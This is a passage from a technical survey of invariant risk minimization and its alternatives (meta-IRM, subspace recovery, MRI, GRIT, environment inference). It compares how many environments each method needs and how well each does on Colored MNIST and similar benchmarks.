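If the features contain only shape, the distributions should nearly coincide and the penalty should be close to zero, whereas if they contain colour, different classifiers fit different environments. To save time, Lin and colleagues obtain each environment's distribution by moving the centre of the shared distribution by one gradient step. They also use the same random draws for both distributions, so most of the sampling noise cancels. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and 1.1 times as long with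 a larger image network.

The benefit grows as the data shrinks:

| Total training images | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | Network trained without the colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM almost matched the network trained without the colour cue. Its training accuracy was 66.7%, against 86.4% for IRMv1, so it had largely avoided memorisation. When the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units, Bayesian IRM also dropped less than V-REx, falling from 67.4% to 63.5% while V-REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4%.

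The gains were smaller on two harder image datasets. Bayesian IRM scored 78.1% and IRMv1 scored 71.4% on objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds. On photographs joined to MNIST digits, the scores were 59.3% and 51.3%.

The objective does not rule out memorisation. If the feature network memorised the training labels and output them as features, the same classifiers would suit every environment and the penalty would again be near zero. The method therefore relies on training not producing such features, which the theory does not guarantee, although the experiments support it. The image tests all used two environments, so they do not show whether Bayesian IRM would allow the data to be split into more, smaller environments.

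### How much data does the theory require?

Ahuja and colleagues calculate how many training examples are enough for IRMv1 to come close to the invariant predictor. They study a version that minimises training loss among predictors whose average squared derivative is at most a small number ε. For linear regression with sufficiently diverse environments, it is enough that the total number of examples exceeds

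(16·L⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ),

where L is the largest possible derivative for one example, H is the number of candidate predictors and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The squared distance between the learned and the invariant coefficients is then at most ε. Halving ε quadruples the requirement. With L = 1, a thousand candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 1.7 million examples. This guarantee is sufficient but far from necessary, since IRMv1 works on Colored MNIST with 50,000.

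The formula uses the total number of examples, not the number per environment. This is possible because Ahuja and colleagues' paired estimate averages over all the pairs in the dataset, and each environment only has to supply complete pairs. The number of environments enters through the diversity condition, which requires the environments to be in general position.

Splitting can still raise the data requirement indirectly. A more general bound in the same paper grows with 1/κ², where κ is the distance between the threshold ε and the nearest penalty of any candidate predictor. The best threshold for separating a shape rule with zero penalty from a colour rule with a penalty of 0.0075 is halfway between the two penalties. If many intermediate environments reduce the colour rule's penalty to 0.0025, κ shrinks to a third and the bound grows ninefold.

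The linear theorem also assumes that predictors don't have coefficients close to zero, which rules out the collapse that Dranker and colleagues observed. For infinite sets of predictors, a measure of model complexity replaces H, and larger models need more data. Lin and colleagues' results with wider networks are consistent with this. Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected an error in the proof of the linear theorem without changing their main conclusions. Their experiments all use two training environments, so they test how accuracy depends on the amount of data but not on the number of environments.

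### Many small or continuous environments

In some datasets the natural environments are tiny, such as the few photographs each person uploads, and squaring the average derivative works badly. In the extreme case of one image per environment, the penalty is the average of the squared derivatives of individual images, and it no longer compares environments. Its value is about 0.38 for the colour rule, 0.31 for the ERM rule, 0.23 for the shape rule and zero for a model that always outputs zero. It also approaches zero for a network that has memorised every label, so a large λ favours either memorising the labels or always outputting zero.

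The product of two derivatives from the same environment avoids the bias and needs only two images. For a fixed predictor, one can average these products over thousands of small environments. Take 50,000 images, flip rates spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.2, and the colour-only rule:

| Environments | Images in each | Signal | Standard error of the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
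| 330 | about 150 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

The standard errors are for an average over all possible pairs within each environment. With 330 environments, the signal is still about seven times its standard error, although the bias of the ordinary penalty would be as large as the signal. Hundreds of environments are therefore workable in principle, provided the network does not memorise the images. With two images per environment, the signal is barely detectable.

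Other datasets have a continuous variable, such as the date of each photograph, instead of separate environments. One has to divide its range into intervals, and a few are enough if there is only one spurious feature. Suppose the colour flip rate rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 over the period. Two equal intervals preserve 75% of the variance in the flip rate, three preserve 89% and five preserve 96%. Finer divisions add little signal and leave fewer images in each interval.

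Variables other than dates can also define environments. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, whose work Choe and colleagues mention, used types of question or clusters of similar inputs when training models to answer questions about images. With several spurious features, the choice of variable matters more than the number of intervals. In the equal-variance Gaussian model, for example, if the spurious means of all the intervals lie on one line, using every interval rules out no more predictors than using two.

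## Which methods get by with fewer environments, and how well do they work?

In the linear case, each environment adds only one equation to IRM's constraint, so IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. Some methods try to avoid this requirement by optimising the IRM problem differently or by extracting more constraints from each environment. Others limit what the model can use, or replace environments with another source of information. Under strong assumptions, two environments can be enough for any number of spurious features, and pairs of images can make environments unnecessary. But most of the image experiments involve a single spurious feature, and IRMv1 already needs only two environments in that case.

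### Meta-IRM: adapting on one environment, scoring on another

Bae and colleagues' meta-IRM keeps the two-level form of the IRM problem. It borrows its procedure from model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network so that a few gradient steps adapt it well to a new task. In meta-IRM, environments take the place of tasks. Each update of the network's parameters θ has five steps:

1. Take a trial gradient step on environment i, which gives θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Rᵢ(θ), where α is the step size.
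2. Measure the adapted network's loss on a different environment, Rⱼ(θᵢ′).
3. Return to θ and repeat with the other environments.
4. Add up these losses, plus a small multiple of their standard deviation.
5. Change θ to reduce this total, taking into account how θ affects the trial steps.

For a small α, the loss in step 2 is approximately

Rⱼ(θ) − α·(∇Rᵢ · ∇Rⱼ).

The second term rewards parameters at which the two environments' gradients point the same way. At the ERM solution for two equally large environments, these gradients are exact opposites, so the term becomes a penalty of α times the squared norm of either gradient. This resembles the IRMv1 penalty, but it uses the gradient with respect to all the network's parameters instead of a single multiplier.

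If both steps use the same environment, the extra term is −α times that environment's own squared gradient, which compares nothing across environments. Bae and colleagues tested this version and two others on ordinary Colored MNIST. The last column again estimates the accuracy gained, in points, when colour agrees with the label:

| Version of meta-IRM | Accuracy at p = 0.1 | Accuracy at p = 0.9 (reversed) | Colour advantage |
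|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No penalty on the spread of losses | 73.0 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 3.2 | 11.0 |
| First-order shortcut | 62.6 ± 5.5 | 59.1 ± 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Same environment for both steps | 89.3 ± 1.6 | 13.6 ± 6.6 | 94.6 |

Scoring on a different environment reduces the network's reliance on colour by far the most. Without it, the network predicts almost entirely from colour. The spread penalty removes most of the remaining reliance.

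The first-order shortcut saves computation by ignoring how θ affects the trial step. For a single small step, this halves the reward for aligned gradients. The resulting networks use little colour but also recognise digits poorly, and their scores vary widely between runs.

Meta-IRM also works on sentences with misleading punctuation. With 25% label noise, it scored 62.2% on the reversed sentences, practically the same as IRMv1's 62.0%. Without label noise, it scored 73.0%, compared with 67.4% for IRMv1.

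No theorem establishes how many environments meta-IRM needs. Meta-IRM scored 54.5% when Bae and colleagues added the corner patch, so there is no good evidence that it overcomes the shortage of environments.

### Matching features given the label

A second family of methods compares the features given the label, whereas IRM compares the expected label given the features. With these methods, each environment supplies a vector of feature means and a covariance matrix, which provide far more than one equation.

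These methods need a stronger assumption, which IRM does not require. Within each class, the invariant features must have the same distribution in every environment, or at least the same means or covariances. Colored MNIST satisfies this assumption.

#### Subspace recovery

Wang and colleagues propose two algorithms for the linear Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. One of them, ISR-Mean, averages the positive examples in each environment and finds the directions in which these averages differ. It discards those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. ISR-Mean needs k + 1 environments, as does the regression version in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*.

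ISR-Cov needs only two environments, whatever k is. It computes the covariance matrix of the positive examples in each environment and subtracts one matrix from the other. The invariant part cancels, leaving the spurious part multiplied by the difference between the two spurious variances, σ₁² − σ₂². A single subtraction therefore reveals all the spurious dimensions.

This works only if the spurious variances differ between environments. In the earlier Gaussian example with spurious means (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), all variances equal 1, so the subtraction gives zero and ISR-Cov learns nothing. If the variances differ only slightly, sampling noise can hide the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore built a version that combines several pairs of environments. Both algorithms also require the number of invariant dimensions to keep as an input.

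Wang and colleagues checked how many environments each method needs, using simulated data with five invariant features, five spurious features and 10,000 examples per environment. In a Gaussian task with equal variances, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five environments, while IRMv1 needed more. When they made the spurious variances differ, ISR-Cov matched the best invariant predictor with two environments.

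Photographs and text do not follow a linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied the algorithms to the features of trained networks and replaced only the last layer. They tested this on three datasets with spurious correlations: in Waterbirds, the background correlates with the bird's species; in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gender correlates with hair colour; and in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, negation correlates with contradiction. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of examples. The last column is Group DRO, a rival method that minimises the loss on the worst group.

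| Dataset | ERM | ERM + ISR-Mean | ERM + ISR-Cov | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

Replacing the last layer helps considerably, but Group DRO does better on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues treated each value of the spurious attribute as an environment, so the environment labels identify the one feature to discard. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether ISR-Cov can use two environments to remove many features that the labels don't identify.

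#### Iterative feature matching

Chen and colleagues assume that the covariance matrices of the spurious features include a random component that differs between environments. Their algorithm divides the environments into groups and uses one group per round. The first round finds the largest set of directions in which the second moments of the features, given the label, match across the group. Each later round searches within the remaining directions using a new group. The algorithm stops when the number of directions left equals the number of invariant dimensions, which it needs as an input.

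A spurious direction that matches by coincidence in one group of environments is unlikely to match in the next. With high probability, each round at least halves the remaining spurious dimensions without removing an invariant one. Reducing 32 spurious dimensions to one takes about five halvings, and reducing 1,024 to one takes about ten. The number of environments needed therefore grows with the logarithm of k, ignoring smaller factors.

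Chen and colleagues mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it "extremely brittle". Wang and colleagues say it resembles ISR-Cov. The criticism is that such algorithms rely on exact details of the data model and do not extend to other settings, whereas feature matching can be added to ordinary neural networks.

In simulations with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, Chen and colleagues used 3 to 15 environments of 1,000 examples each. Iterative matching was the most accurate method for a given number of environments, and it needed far fewer than IRM or ERM.

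Chen and colleagues also tested matching on images by adding a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST digits, with the noise related to the digit in training but not at test. The full algorithm was unsuitable because it chooses directions without regard to whether they help recognise digits, so they trained networks to classify and match features at the same time. Matching at several layers worked better than matching only at the last one. This supports feature matching in general, but the guarantee does not cover these networks.

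#### MRI

Huh and Baidya attribute IRMv1's failures to the indirect way IRM compares environments. IRM requires the average label in each environment to equal a common standard set by the model's output, rather than comparing environments with each other. IRMv1 reduces this requirement to a single average per environment, and the standard then varies between environments too.

An alternative, MRI ("mirror reflected IRM"), requires the model's average output given the label to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires the average of output times label to be equal across environments, and assumes that the mix of labels is constant.

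The two-bit model shows the advantage. Let a be the output when shape and colour both point to label 1, and b the output when only shape does. With label noise α, the average of output times label is (1 − α)a − αb over images whose colour matches the label, and (1 − α)b − αa over the rest. Two environments with different flip rates have equal averages only if these two expressions are equal, which means a = b. The output then ignores colour at any level of label noise, whereas IRMv1 can keep using colour when the noise is low.

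MRI does not reduce the number of environments needed. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear model if E > k and the environments are in general position. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, theirs does not require Gaussian noise or binary labels. They also report that MRI-v1 strongly outperforms IRMv1 on image tasks.

### Limiting what the model can use

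A model with less capacity has fewer ways to combine spurious features. However, limiting capacity does not target spurious features, and in Colored MNIST it could exclude shape rather than colour, because shape is the weaker predictor.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) add an information bottleneck to IRM in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The representation must meet the invariance constraint while carrying as little information as possible, as measured by its entropy. In practice, they penalise its variance. They mainly target the case where the invariant features already predict the label as well as possible. Using a redundant spurious feature then violates no constraint, but the bottleneck penalises the extra information it adds.

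Shape does not determine the label this well in Colored MNIST, so the bottleneck can discourage the model from using it. With cross-entropy loss, using colour alone lowers ERM's loss by 0.27 compared with guessing, and adding shape lowers it by only another 0.07. A bottleneck without an invariance penalty therefore makes the model drop shape before colour. The invariance penalty removes the advantage of using colour, but if the bottleneck is too strong, a constant output still gives a lower total loss, including penalties, than reading the digit.

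In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) limit the number of active connections in the network throughout IRM training. They argue that overfitting lets large networks pick up spurious features. Pruning a network after training can discard the invariant features, so they impose the limit from the start, while training can still determine which features the active connections encode.

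The counting argument suggests how sparsity could reduce the number of environments needed. Suppose the inputs are separate features and a linear model may use at most s of them. Any misleading combination then contains at most s spurious features, so E has to exceed s instead of k, under the same conditions as before. With a hundred spurious features and a limit of three, four environments would be enough instead of 101. But the limit must be high enough to include all the useful invariant features, and limiting the connections in an image network is not the same as limiting the number of visual cues it uses.

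### Pairs of images instead of environments

Environments give indirect evidence of what to ignore. A photograph of the same bird against two backgrounds gives direct evidence. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use such pairs to remove spurious directions from the features of a pretrained network:

1. Compute the features of both images in each pair and subtract them.
2. Find the r directions in which these differences are largest overall.
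3. Remove those directions from the features of all training images.
4. Train a classifier on what remains, using ERM, IRMv1 or another objective.

The pairs must vary every spurious feature, but they need no environment labels. A few kinds of pair can therefore replace many environments. A value of r that is too small leaves spurious directions in place, and one that is too large can remove useful directions. If the differences also contain random noise, the error in the estimated directions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs.

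For their Colored MNIST variant, Bai and colleagues made 256 pairs, each showing one digit in both colours. They used features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, and chose settings on held-out colour environments. An alternative use of the same pairs, a consistency penalty, discourages the classifier from giving the two images different outputs. The accuracies in the reversed environment were:

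| Training objective | Without pairs | With consistency penalty | With GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| V-REx | 54.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Fishr | 65.3% | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% |

ERM trained with the pairs beat every objective in the table trained without them. Adding IRMv1 raised the score by another 2.4 points, so the invariance penalty contributes little once the colour direction is removed. These scores can be compared with one another but not with the original Colored MNIST scores, which come from networks trained on pixels.

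Bai and colleagues also tested GRIT on UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object are both spuriously correlated with the type of car. ERM classified 20.4% of the worst group correctly. GRIT raised this to 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, and to 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object. With 128 pairs of each kind, accuracy reached 71.9%, so covering both features mattered more than having many pairs for one.

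In a second test, MNIST digits had two colour cues. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time in training, and this correlation was reversed at test. With 4,096 noisy pairs, GRIT scored 80.0% and the consistency penalty scored 71.4%. The features were artificial, and GRIT removed two directions, the known number of spurious ones. Someone with ordinary photographs would have to know what to vary and obtain images in which nothing else important changes.

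### Using the order of the data

Data often arrive in sequence while conditions change, so their order can contain evidence of those changes, which shuffling destroys. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) trains a network to produce features in which a statistical detector cannot find the changes.

For a change like the one in Colored MNIST, the detector measures the distance from each image's features to the nearest features among earlier images with the same label. It then ranks this distance among the earlier distances. If the order of the data carries no information, all ranks are equally likely. The detector tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that some ranks are more likely than others, and this capital grows quickly if the features drift. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on this capital.

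The method doesn't require anyone to divide the data into environments. It was tested on a two-dimensional version of Colored MNIST in which the flip rate rose gradually from 0 to 0.3 during training. When the spurious feature reversed, the method's accuracy came close to the 75% limit, while ERM's collapsed.

On Colored MNIST, Majumdar reports performance "very similar to IRM" for a method that isn't given the point where the flip rate changes. But the task was easier than the original, because the flip rates were 0.1 in the first half of the data and 0.4 in the second, instead of 0.1 and 0.2. With these rates, colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time on average, no more often than shape. The variance of the flip rates, which determines the strength of the evidence against colour, is also nine times as large as in the original.

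Majumdar lists three ways the method can fail. Something that changes later may stay constant in the training data, the detector may be too weak, or there may be no useful representation that hides the shift, even though an invariant prediction rule exists. Example 1 is a case of the third failure, because hiding the shift would mean discarding X₁, as in domain adaptation.

### Training against invented environments

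Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, generate new environments from the training data. They assume that the label depends on the image and a hidden variable in the same way in every environment, but that the relation between the image and the hidden variable changes. An operation they call a representation transplant alters only the part of an image's features that reflects this changing relation.

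Training is a game between an adversary and a learner. The adversary uses transplants to construct a plausible environment in which the current classifier does badly. The learner then finds a classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over all the environments constructed so far. The game ends when that loss stops changing.

On Colored MNIST, this method scored 76.0% in the reversed environment, compared with 10.2% for IRM and 10.0% for ERM. The comparison is unusually fair in that all three used DomainBed's data and network, the same number of trial settings, and validation on the training environments alone. No other method in the comparison scored above 10.5%.

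The score is also slightly above the 75% that a perfect shape-only model would reach. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's plots of error rates during training show that many of their models were 58% to 65% accurate in the training environments but 70% to 78% accurate at test. A model with 62% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy would be right about 59% of the time when colour agrees with the label and 78% when it disagrees. If the selected models resemble these, they had partly learned to predict the opposite of what colour indicates, as Fishr did in Ramé and colleagues' experiment.

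The theory offers only limited support for the result. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that the game finds the best worst-case classifier, but they assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a new environment that transplants can reach. Suitable transplants also require at least (E + 2)·r feature dimensions, where E is the number of environments and r is the number of dimensions the transplants can alter. With two environments and 128 features, r can be at most 32. In the experiment, the error stayed at about 23% up to r = 113, so something other than the proven mechanism must explain the success above r = 32.

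The gains were small or absent on photographs and drawings. The method averaged 84.6% on PACS, below ERM's 85.5%. It had the highest average on OfficeHome, 69.3%, compared with 68.7% for the next best method.

### Inferring environments from pooled data

An algorithm might try to reconstruct missing environment labels. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) first train a reference model with ERM. They then split the training data into environments that maximise this model's invariance penalty, and train an invariant model on them.

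If the reference model follows colour, images whose colour matches the label push the derivative in the penalty one way and the rest push it the other way, so the most extreme division separates the two groups. The inferred environments therefore have colour flip rates of 0 and 1, while shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both. They provide better evidence against colour than the original environments do.

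The same procedure does harm if the reference model relies on shape, as it would with low label noise. The procedure then splits the images by whether their shape matches the label, so IRM discards shape.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. Without environment labels, it is impossible to learn invariant features from mixed data unless one adds assumptions or information. Two histories of the same Colored MNIST images show why:

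- In one, label noise is 25% throughout. The colour flip rate is 0.1 in half of the data and 0.2 in the other half.
- In the other, the colour flip rate is 0.15 throughout. Label noise is 20% in half of the data and 30% in the other half.

Shuffling the halves together gives the two datasets identical distributions, but the invariant feature is shape in the first history and colour in the second. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

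Lin, Zhu and colleagues use an additional variable, such as the time or place of each photograph, to learn how to divide the data. The variable must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known, but the relation between each spurious feature and the label must vary with it. Someone has to judge whether a variable meets these conditions, because the pooled data alone are not enough to determine this.

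### Which methods could handle colour and patch?

Bae and colleagues' colour-and-patch design is a hard test for all these ideas, because swapping the two flip rates hides the spurious features from IRM. We can apply each criterion to a simplified version in which shape, colour and patch are separate values of +1 or −1. For label 1, the means of colour and patch are 0.8 and 0.6 in the first environment, and 0.6 and 0.8 in the second. The table assumes unlimited data:

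| Criterion | Comparison between the two environments | What it leaves available |
|---|---|---|
| Class means (ISR-Mean) | Colour plus patch averages 1.4 in both | Shape and the sum of the cues |
| Covariance subtraction (ISR-Cov) | Colour's variance is 0.36 and 0.64, the patch's is 0.64 and 0.36 | Shape |
| One round of iterative matching | The sum's second moment is 2.96 in both | Shape and the sum of the cues |
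| MRI-v1, linear model | Equal weights on colour and patch satisfy the constraint | Shape and the sum of the cues |
| Deceptive Risk Minimization | The sum has the same distribution given the label in both | Shape and the sum of the cues |
| IRM limited to one feature | Colour and patch each fail on their own | Shape |
| GRIT with colour pairs and patch pairs | Not needed | Shape |

ISR-Cov succeeds because it imposes a stricter condition than the other matching methods. The sum of the cues has the same variance in both environments, but its covariance with colour by itself changes, and ISR-Cov excludes any direction for which this happens. With 25,000 images per environment, sampling error in the variance differences would be about 0.01, far smaller than the differences of 0.28. In a real network, the result would depend on whether the features represent shape, colour and patch in separate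 linear directions.

The information bottleneck does not solve the problem. A representation that records only whether colour and patch both point to label 1 has the same relation to the label in both environments. It is also simpler than shape, carrying 0.95 bits of information compared with 1 bit, and more predictive, with a loss of 0.38 compared with 0.56.

Inferring new environments would not help either. Splitting the images by whether the ERM rule classifies them correctly exposes the two cues, but the accuracy of shape would also differ between the groups, at 80% in one and 18% in the other.

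Published tests with several spurious features cover only some of these methods. Wang and colleagues used five spurious features and Chen and colleagues used 32, both in simulated Gaussian data. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues tested the information bottleneck on the same family of simulated tasks that Wang and colleagues used. GRIT handled two spurious features in UrbanCars and in the digits with two colour cues, but it used pairs chosen to reveal both features. In the Colored MNIST results for Deceptive Risk Minimization and representation transplants, colour is the only spurious feature. Of the methods in this section, only meta-IRM has a published score on the colour-and-patch images.
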